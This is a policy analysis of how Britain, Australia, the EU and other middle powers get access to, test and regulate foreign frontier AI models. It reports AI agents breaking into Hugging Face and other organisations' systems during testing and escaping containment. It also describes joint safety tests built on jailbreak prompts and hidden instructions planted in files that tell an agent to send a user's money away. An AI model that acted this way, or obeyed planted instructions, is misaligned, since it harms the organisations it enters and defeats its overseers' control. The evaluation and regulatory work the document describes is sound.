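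On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

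The official's description could be accurate. British testers may have received Astra early because American agencies had already finished reviewing it. In that case, the policy put British testing after the US review without preventing it. But if the US review ends just before the launch, British testers have no time to find a flaw, let alone get it fixed.

Access returned on about 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls this a reversal of US policy.

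How much access Britain lost and regained is less clear than the announcement suggests. The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access and that the government did not list all the models under evaluation. The 17-day count also leaves out the earlier refusal of Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

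These events prompted Cavanaugh and Camilleri's statement in November that the institute's access "has been under threat". They attribute this to the institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill. Legally, access does depend on that goodwill, but in September it was not enough, because the companies' own government had asked them to wait. The institute therefore needs permission from both the developers and their government, and its formal relationship with the developers covers only the first.

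Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should put more effort into work that doesn't require early access, such as helping British testing companies meet common standards or studying how to identify and trace AI agents. Both would be useful, and the institute's free testing software, Inspect, already gives it influence over how others work. But neither would help the government find out what an unreleased American model can do. If the institute moved staff away from pre-release evaluations, Britain would be less vulnerable to losing access, mainly because it would be using that access less.

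### What ministers and MPs propose

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually be appropriate, but that the institute already had early access to recent models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The events of September weakened that argument for waiting to legislate.

In his October speech he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Ministers are considering using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services, according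 to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The government then went further by tabling a new clause for the bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. If Parliament passes the clause and ministers use it, Britain would have a legal basis to demand the access it now has to request. A company that had promised Washington it would hold back a model would then face conflicting demands from two governments.

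MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. They propose a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules (Society for Computers and Law, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

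There is a good argument for keeping the tester separate from the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that regulatory powers would threaten the AI Security Institute's standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them. But Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* points out that the AI Security Institute has no power to respond if it finds a serious risk. The committee's plan addresses both concerns, provided the testers can share what they learn with the regulator. Developers may still be guarded, though, if the regulator can use every finding against them.

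On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The offer could help governments that have no testers, but its value for testing unreleased American models depends on the access that Britain had just struggled to keep.

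### Evaluators inside the companies

Even with guaranteed access before release, governments and independent researchers may learn late what models can do. Burnham was responding to de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). In it, the institute's directors warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, according to a summary by Inc. Russia. Much of the data in the letter came from the developers' own estimates, so even the best-funded institute in the world relied on the companies for part of its warning.

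Embedded evaluators might close some of this gap. These are outside experts who work inside a company for a long period and can follow a model through training and internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

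Embedded evaluators could have the same weakness as the auditors under the White House accord if the company chooses them and decides what they see. They might also have to keep their most important findings confidential.

The two companies' pledges give foreign governments no right to appoint an evaluator or read the findings. UK AISI could ask to send its own staff, and its San Francisco office would make that practical, but American export law could still prevent it. The Commerce Department's June letter barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a similar order could presumably bar a British evaluator working in the company's office.

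It would be simpler for Britain to ask evaluators already in place for a regular summary of serious incidents and new dangerous capabilities in models still in internal use. The summary could leave out weights and attack methods. The developer would have to agree, and the White House might want to read it first.

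## Which tests should a smaller country run itself, and which can it take from others?

Few countries could copy Britain's institute, even if developers gave them access. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have smaller bodies, and the European Commission's AI Office tests models for the EU. A dash in this table marks a gap in the comparison, not "none".

| Body | Start | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Part in international joint tests |
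|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.4m over four years; still recruiting as it began work | None to Claude Mythos by April 2026 | Ran models in two of three |
| Canada | 2024 | About A$50m over five years | Developers take part by agreement; extent unclear | Translated and analysed; no recorded model runs |
| Japan | 2024 | — | Developers take part by agreement; extent unclear | Ran models in one |
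| South Korea | 2024 | — | — | Ran models in one |
| Singapore | 2024 | About A$11m a year | — | Helped lead all three |
| India | Announced 2025 | — | — | Not a member of the network |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | — | — | Ran models in one |

The budget figures come from ADM+S, an Australian research centre. They work out at about A$7 million a year for Australia's institute, A$10 million for Canada's and A$11 million for Singapore's. Britain allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review.

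Money probably helps a country get access to models for testing, because developers want testers who can find something useful and keep a dangerous model contained, but it doesn't seem to fully explain who gets access. An Australian MP argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that developers let Britain test Mythos, and gave Australia no such opportunity, because Britain spends 16 times as much. But CAISI has agreements with the main American developers on a budget of US$10 million a year, which isn't vastly more than Singapore spends, and Britain didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its much larger budget.

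Australia's institute is the newest of these with a known budget, and the government planned to open it in early 2026, according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. Planning papers from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) gave priority to hiring technical experts who could start assessing frontier models. The minister, Tim Ayres, said the institute would advise rather than regulate, AAP reported. It works with the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO, the national science agency.

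A country can start testing without an AI safety institute. Nine months before Australia announced its institute, researchers from CSIRO's Data61 contributed to an international test described in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The EU AI Office is the only body in the table with power to act on what it finds, but it buys some of its expertise. Schwab and colleagues report that METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has a contract to help the office assess the risk of losing control of a model. The Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. Singapore and India put more effort into publishing methods that companies can choose to use.

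### The international network

All of these except India belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with France, Kenya, the UK and the US. The American institute founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the network's work, which is mostly about how to test models well.

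The US is still a member of the network and hosted the San Diego meeting. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's aims in the network are technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The participant lists for the second and third joint tests do not include CAISI, although the third test used software it had written.

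According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and consider different languages and cultures. The members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators.

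How much a tester should disclose is not settled. The Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as biological or cyber test questions and jailbreak details, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Membership in the network doesn't guarantee access to models. Britain was coordinating the network in September 2026 when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's institute their newest models.

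### Three joint tests

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent correct, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The three teams exchanged code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the model's answers and the maximum answer length it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

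Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, this time because the institutes had prompted the model differently, not because of a bug. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. The institutes picked easy public tests because they wanted to compare procedures, so the scores are weak evidence about safety. But they are a good reason to distrust a gap of a few points between two models tested by different people.

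The second exercise examined whether safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The answers were graded first by a third language model and then by people who knew each language.

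The human graders accepted an average of 85 per cent of one model's answers and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though English did worse than other languages on privacy. Jailbreaks were the main weakness, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Each result comes from a single run, and most languages had few human graders, so small differences between languages don't mean much.

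The automatic grader did worse than the humans, disagreeing with them on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Its most common error was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man at a given address could be used for a DNA test. The model raised legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The automatic grader accepted this answer, which the human grader had rejected.

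The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Two unnamed models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for carrying them out. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.

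The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one 23 per cent. An agent failed if it did harm, but also if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

UK AISI led separate tests of hacking ability on two open models, with the EU AI Office and Australia also running them. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than most of the settings the testers varied. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt hardly improved its success rate. That may hold only for these models, because limits on text did matter in UK AISI's own tests.

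Nine members took part in the second and third exercises, but they didn't share the work evenly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. The records don't show Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues accept that the records may be incomplete and that Canada may have chosen its role.

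In the agent tests, the automatic graders disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff could mark a Kiswahili answer differently from the grader, but they had no control over the grader's design. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, isn't in the network.

### Who should run which tests?

Testing whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company requires the developer's cooperation, a secure laboratory and often classified knowledge. Britain and the United States already run these tests. A model's answers about pathogens will be much the same in Canberra as in London, so a small institute gains little by repeating the test. It would probably do better to ask for the detailed results and send one or two people to work with the British team, so that someone at home understands the results.

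Once a model is on sale, a country needs only an ordinary account to check whether known jailbreaks work and whether an update has changed the model's behaviour. Open-weight models allow more testing. In the third joint exercise, France ran a complete set of tests on a model it hosted itself, and South Korea compared larger and smaller versions of several models.

Countries can share this work so that their institutes don't all run the same test on the same release. The results come too late to affect the launch, but a ministry can still use them to decide whether to buy the model. Testers who attack a model's safeguards through a normal account risk losing the account or facing legal threats, so a government should get the developer's written permission first.

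A country will mostly have to run its own tests of its languages, laws, public services and infrastructure, because nobody abroad has much reason to do so. Canada's work on Cantonese for the second exercise shows how specific these tests can get. Machine translation kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct much of the output. The Canadian team then judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to be malicious no longer made sense as tests.

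Governments can also test the systems they buy. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before a generative AI system goes into use and after a major model update. In New South Wales, government agencies have to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception.

The Medicare portal would have been a good subject for a domestic test. Services Australia could have run an agent on a copy of the portal to see how it got in. A British tester wouldn't have had the copy, and Australia would have had good reasons not to share it.

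Domestic testing can require little computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of GPU time for part of its speech recognition work, according to Adan and colleagues. They also describe a study of fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries that needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, though researchers elsewhere designed it and analysed the results. A shortage of evaluation expertise and authority, rather than of computing power, held the hospitals back.

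Some tests need both early access and local knowledge. For example, testing whether jailbreaks in Kiswahili work on an unreleased model requires access to the model and someone who speaks the language. Kenya could write the prompts and grade the answers while UK AISI runs the model. Adan and colleagues would object that this leaves Kenya dependent on the institute that has the computing hardware. They want every participant to have direct access to the model and lead part of the exercise. Their approach seems right for released models, but the developer is unlikely to agree to it for unreleased ones. In that case, having Kenya write the prompts and grade the answers is better than not testing in Kiswahili at all.

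### How much does a second test add?

Suppose a model has 100 dangerous flaws. A foreign institute misses 20 of them, and a weaker domestic institute misses 50. If the two make their mistakes independently, the domestic institute also misses half of the foreign institute's 20, leaving 10 flaws that neither finds.

Now suppose the domestic institute has copied the foreign one's methods. It still misses 50 flaws, but these include 18 of the 20 that the foreign institute missed, so 18 get past both. The second test has added two flaws to the list, whereas an independent one would have added ten. In general:

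share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

This gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent in the first case and 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent in the second.

Improving the domestic institute's testing doesn't necessarily reduce the number of flaws that both it and the foreign institute miss. Suppose the domestic institute improves until it misses only 20 flaws, but the foreign institute still misses 18 of those too. Those 18 remain undetected. A mediocre domestic institute would add more than an excellent one if it tested for flaws the foreign institute overlooks and the excellent one didn't.

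Nobody can measure this overlap directly, because it consists of flaws that nobody has found, but shared tools are a sign of it. If ten institutes had used the automatic grader from the second exercise, all ten might have accepted the answer about the lock of hair. The network's work on common methods makes tests more alike, and therefore more likely to miss the same things.

Repeating another institute's test is a good way to find the testers' own mistakes. Singapore, for example, corrected its mathematics score because two other institutes had run the same test. But repeating a test won't reveal a danger it wasn't designed to detect. A small institute could rerun a sample of the foreign tests it relies on and spend most of its time on tests nobody else has tried.

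### Using foreign results without giving up the decision

A smaller country has strong reasons not to do more than that. People who can design these tests are scarce, and every institute that wants early access takes up some of the developer's time. France's evaluation institute advises testers with limited resources to start by asking what decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Many repeats of British tests would be hard to justify by that standard, because the smaller country's government would do the same thing whatever the result.

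A government with no testers of its own can't interpret other countries' results well. An official who reads that an agent passed 46 per cent of its safety tasks needs someone to explain that refusing a harmless request counted as a failure. Chatham House advises even countries that align themselves closely with the US or China to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign AI systems, so that they still have options if the terms get worse. Foreign results can also stop coming, as CAISI's public reports did in June 2026.

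Medicines regulators can use foreign work and still make their own decisions. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration can rely on an assessment by a trusted foreign regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, instead of reviewing all the evidence from scratch, but it still decides whether to approve the medicine. The regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland divide up the review of some new medicines, and each then makes its own decision.

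AI institutes could divide their work in much the same way, but they get far less information. When the Australian regulator relies on a foreign assessment, it gets the full report, including the parts that aren't public. It also gets the manufacturer's data and can ask the manufacturer questions. A government relying on a British AI test may have only a published summary, without the transcripts or the full list of tasks.

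Companies also have to report serious side effects once a medicine is on sale, and they need the regulator's agreement to change it significantly. Regulators get all this because a company can't sell a drug without their approval, and most AI institutes have no such power. But UK AISI and CAISI could share more with other institutes without a change in the law. They could provide the full report with the dangerous details removed, the exact version of the model they tested and the logs from a sample of runs. Three institutes used logs to resolve their disagreement over the mathematics scores in 2024. They didn't need the developer's permission to share those logs because the model was open-weight, but they would for a closed model.

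## Can a country's own laws bind developers based abroad?

A government can bind foreign AI developers to some extent by setting conditions for selling in its market, as a medicines regulator does. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. But this power depends on the developer wanting to sell there, so it is weaker against developers willing to leave the market and against harm from models that aren't for sale.

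### Five legal handles

| Legal handle | Who has to comply | If the developer withholds its model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | The developer, for models it offers in the country | The conditions no longer apply to that model, and local users go without it |
| Local representative | A person or firm in the country that deals with officials for the developer | The developer no longer needs one |
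| Procurement terms | Companies that sell to the government | Ministries have to find another supplier |
| Duties on local deployers | Banks, hospitals and others that use the model | Deployers switch to another model |
| Fines | Any company with assets or future sales in the country | The government can still punish past breaches but may struggle to collect |

A local representative gives officials someone to contact and, under the EU's rules, keeps the model's documentation. The representative doesn't hold the weights and can't change the model, so requiring one mainly makes the developer's other duties easier to enforce.

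Procurement terms and duties on deployers can affect foreign developers indirectly. Japan's procurement guideline makes suppliers complete check sheets, but it binds only companies that sell to the government. Its influence may be wider, since a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank tells licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank can drop a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but losing one bank may matter little to a developer in San Francisco.

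Developers that dislike a country's conditions have sometimes withheld their products. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In 2024, Meta kept its new multimodal Llama models out of the EU and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

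A country with a small market has less leverage over foreign developers. A large developer could probably leave Kenya or Nigeria without losing much revenue. Withdrawing an open-weight model also has little effect once people have downloaded it, because they can keep using it.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, violations of fundamental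 rights and models that escape human control. The American review is much narrower because it measures only cyber capability.

A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. Its scientific panel of independent experts can start that process by issuing an alert, which requires a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

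The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns these duties into specific steps. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties some other way.

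Signing doesn't prove compliance either. Schwab and colleagues note that only harmonised European standards would create a legal presumption that a company complies, and none exist yet for general-purpose models. It is also unclear whether a developer must let outsiders test its model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, calls outside testing an obligation for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but Schwab and colleagues find that the EU's rules don't require it.

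Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and tell the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or have the provider withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may first try a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

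Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask during an evaluation for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider gives its own staff. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. UK AISI has to negotiate for this kind of access. The AI Office may find it hard to use all these rights, since Pisonero Hernández reported before August that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

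If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Fines normally take longer. A provider gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine.

Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to be more common than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

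Local companies can help the AI Office find breaches. A firm in Lyon that builds a product on an American model can complain to the Commission if it suspects the developer of breaking the rules. People who work for a developer can report it anonymously. The complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

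The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

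The summer's incidents made the exchange less friendly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests, after a partner mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. On 11 September, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

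Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor.

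Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The EU has the reporting duty that Australia lacked in June, but it still has part of Australia's problem, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

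KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission was planning in early December to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent requests for information. It had not fined a developer under these rules, restricted a model or announced an evaluation of its own.

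Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, so the lack of fines is not yet much evidence of weak enforcement. The lack of evaluations is more concerning. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, notes that the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Until it does, Europe's right to better information about foreign models will not give it much more information in practice.

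### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the EU AI Act covers testing done before a model goes on the market, a question that may decide the case. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development at that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers, Constantin notes, conclude that the exemption leaves the Commission without authority over testing.

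A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This interpretation is awkward because the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape.

Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording of Article 55 helps the Commission because it covers risks that may come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Still, the argument seems easier to make about a model the company later sells than about one it never releases.

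If the agent in the Medicare breach had got into a French ministry's server instead, the Commission would have had no model to withdraw from the market, because OpenAI hadn't released it there. A sales ban wouldn't have removed the agent from OpenAI's own machines either. A fine could still have worked, because OpenAI wants to keep selling its other models in Europe, but the Commission would first have had to win the argument over Article 55.

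A model already on sale is easier to restrict, but restricting it also hurts Europeans who use it. If the European Commission withdrew a leading model, hospitals and banks would lose it much as they lost Fable 5 in June, except that this time their own authorities would have ordered it. Officials will probably reserve that power for very serious cases.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in the study by Schwab and colleagues where a binding law requires developers across the whole economy to assess or manage risks. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act's implementing decree applies the main safety duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of systems above that threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.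 The South Korean model A.X K1 is far below the threshold, so for now these duties probably apply mostly to foreign developers.

A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, for example if it averages a million daily users in the country. A company that fails to appoint one, or disobeys a corrective order, can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000). The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

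No large developer would change a model to avoid a fine of that size. Compliance will depend more on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the Korean government and customers. The act is also less specific about the worst dangers than the EU's rules are. Schwab and colleagues found that it covers risks to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

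### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers went through laws, official guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each relevant section as a separate provision. They sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted who had the duty and whether it was binding. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so readers can tell whether the researchers found no rule or had not finished looking.

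Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Even the binding provisions often don't apply to AI developers. For example, one Brazilian resolution covers the courts' own use of AI, and an Australian standard binds suppliers of internet services. Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would require developers to evaluate their models, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts didn't expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

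Evaluation rules were especially weak. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation were binding, and 90 provided for self-assessment. Most specified a kind of test but not what result would count as a pass. Eleven jurisdictions had a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's could act on its findings.

The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its findings list Article 30 of the Korean act as a binding provision that applies to them. Article 30 requires companies to try to get high-impact AI certified before they offer it. A duty to try is weak, which might explain the discrepancy. Only the EU backs its duty with a large fine.

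This is a working paper, and its figures have limits. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions rather than drawing them at random, so the percentages don't describe middle powers in general. The number of provisions measures how much a country has written, not how strict its rules are. The categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete. The paper also relies on AI-assisted translation for Korean, which is another reason to be cautious about Article 30.

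The paper also records only the written rules, not whether anyone follows them. It may therefore underrate Japan, where companies treat guidance as an order. It also can't show how well the EU enforces its law, because the data stop three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### Do the EU's rules spread to other countries?

Other countries might benefit from the EU's law without passing their own. After the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, many companies rebuilt the systems that handle personal data and had little reason to keep a weaker version for the rest of the world. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues present both sides of the debate over whether it will happen again with AI.

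Christoph (2026) argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary the paperwork. European customers would get full risk assessments and documentation, and others only what their own law requires. Running two levels of paperwork is cheap because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules might eventually force changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025), by contrast, argues that the safety measures in the Code of Practice already apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Making a different model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it.

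Who is right seems to depend on the safety measure. A developer protects a model's weights against theft once, for all its customers. If it retrains the model to refuse help with weapons, the change also applies everywhere unless it maintains two versions. But it can easily vary the filters outside the model from country to country. Developers switched some of these off for British testers, and they could in principle use stricter filters in France than in Kenya.

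EU law requires a developer to report its test results only to the AI Office, even if it sells the model in other countries. The Brussels effect might therefore give Kenya a safer model, but Kenya would depend just as much on others to find out how safe it is.

It is also hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to the EU. Several signatories tested their models before the Code existed, and California's SB 53 also imposes duties on frontier developers. In Schwab and colleagues' account of the dispute, neither side points to a particular model that a developer changed worldwide because of the Code.

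### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He accepts that laws like the EU's formally set conditions only for entering a market. But if a company needs the market and can't build a separate product for it, those conditions become rules about development. He thinks the Code's safety chapter implements the rules very effectively, so his main objection isn't to how the EU wrote them.

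He doubts that the EU can enforce these laws once they become burdensome, because a developer can then ask the US government for help. In his view, such laws worked when officials could negotiate them quietly, as with the GDPR, but AI now gets too much attention from political leaders and voters for that. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to welcome European regulation either. He also thinks a country that tries this would use up its limited influence over Washington on a benefit for the whole world. He would rather see middle powers defend themselves against misuse and make sure AI works well for their own people.

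Some evidence supports his view. Soares reports that in July, after Brussels announced an 890-million-euro fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. By early December, the Commission had not made any frontier developer do anything expensive.

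But the EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on time, and those rules matter most to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the EU's questions, and it was preparing formal proceedings despite Trump's threats. Leicht could still be right, because he expects the real resistance when enforcement starts to hurt. A large fine, or an order to change how OpenAI runs its internal agents, would test his prediction much better than these questions did.

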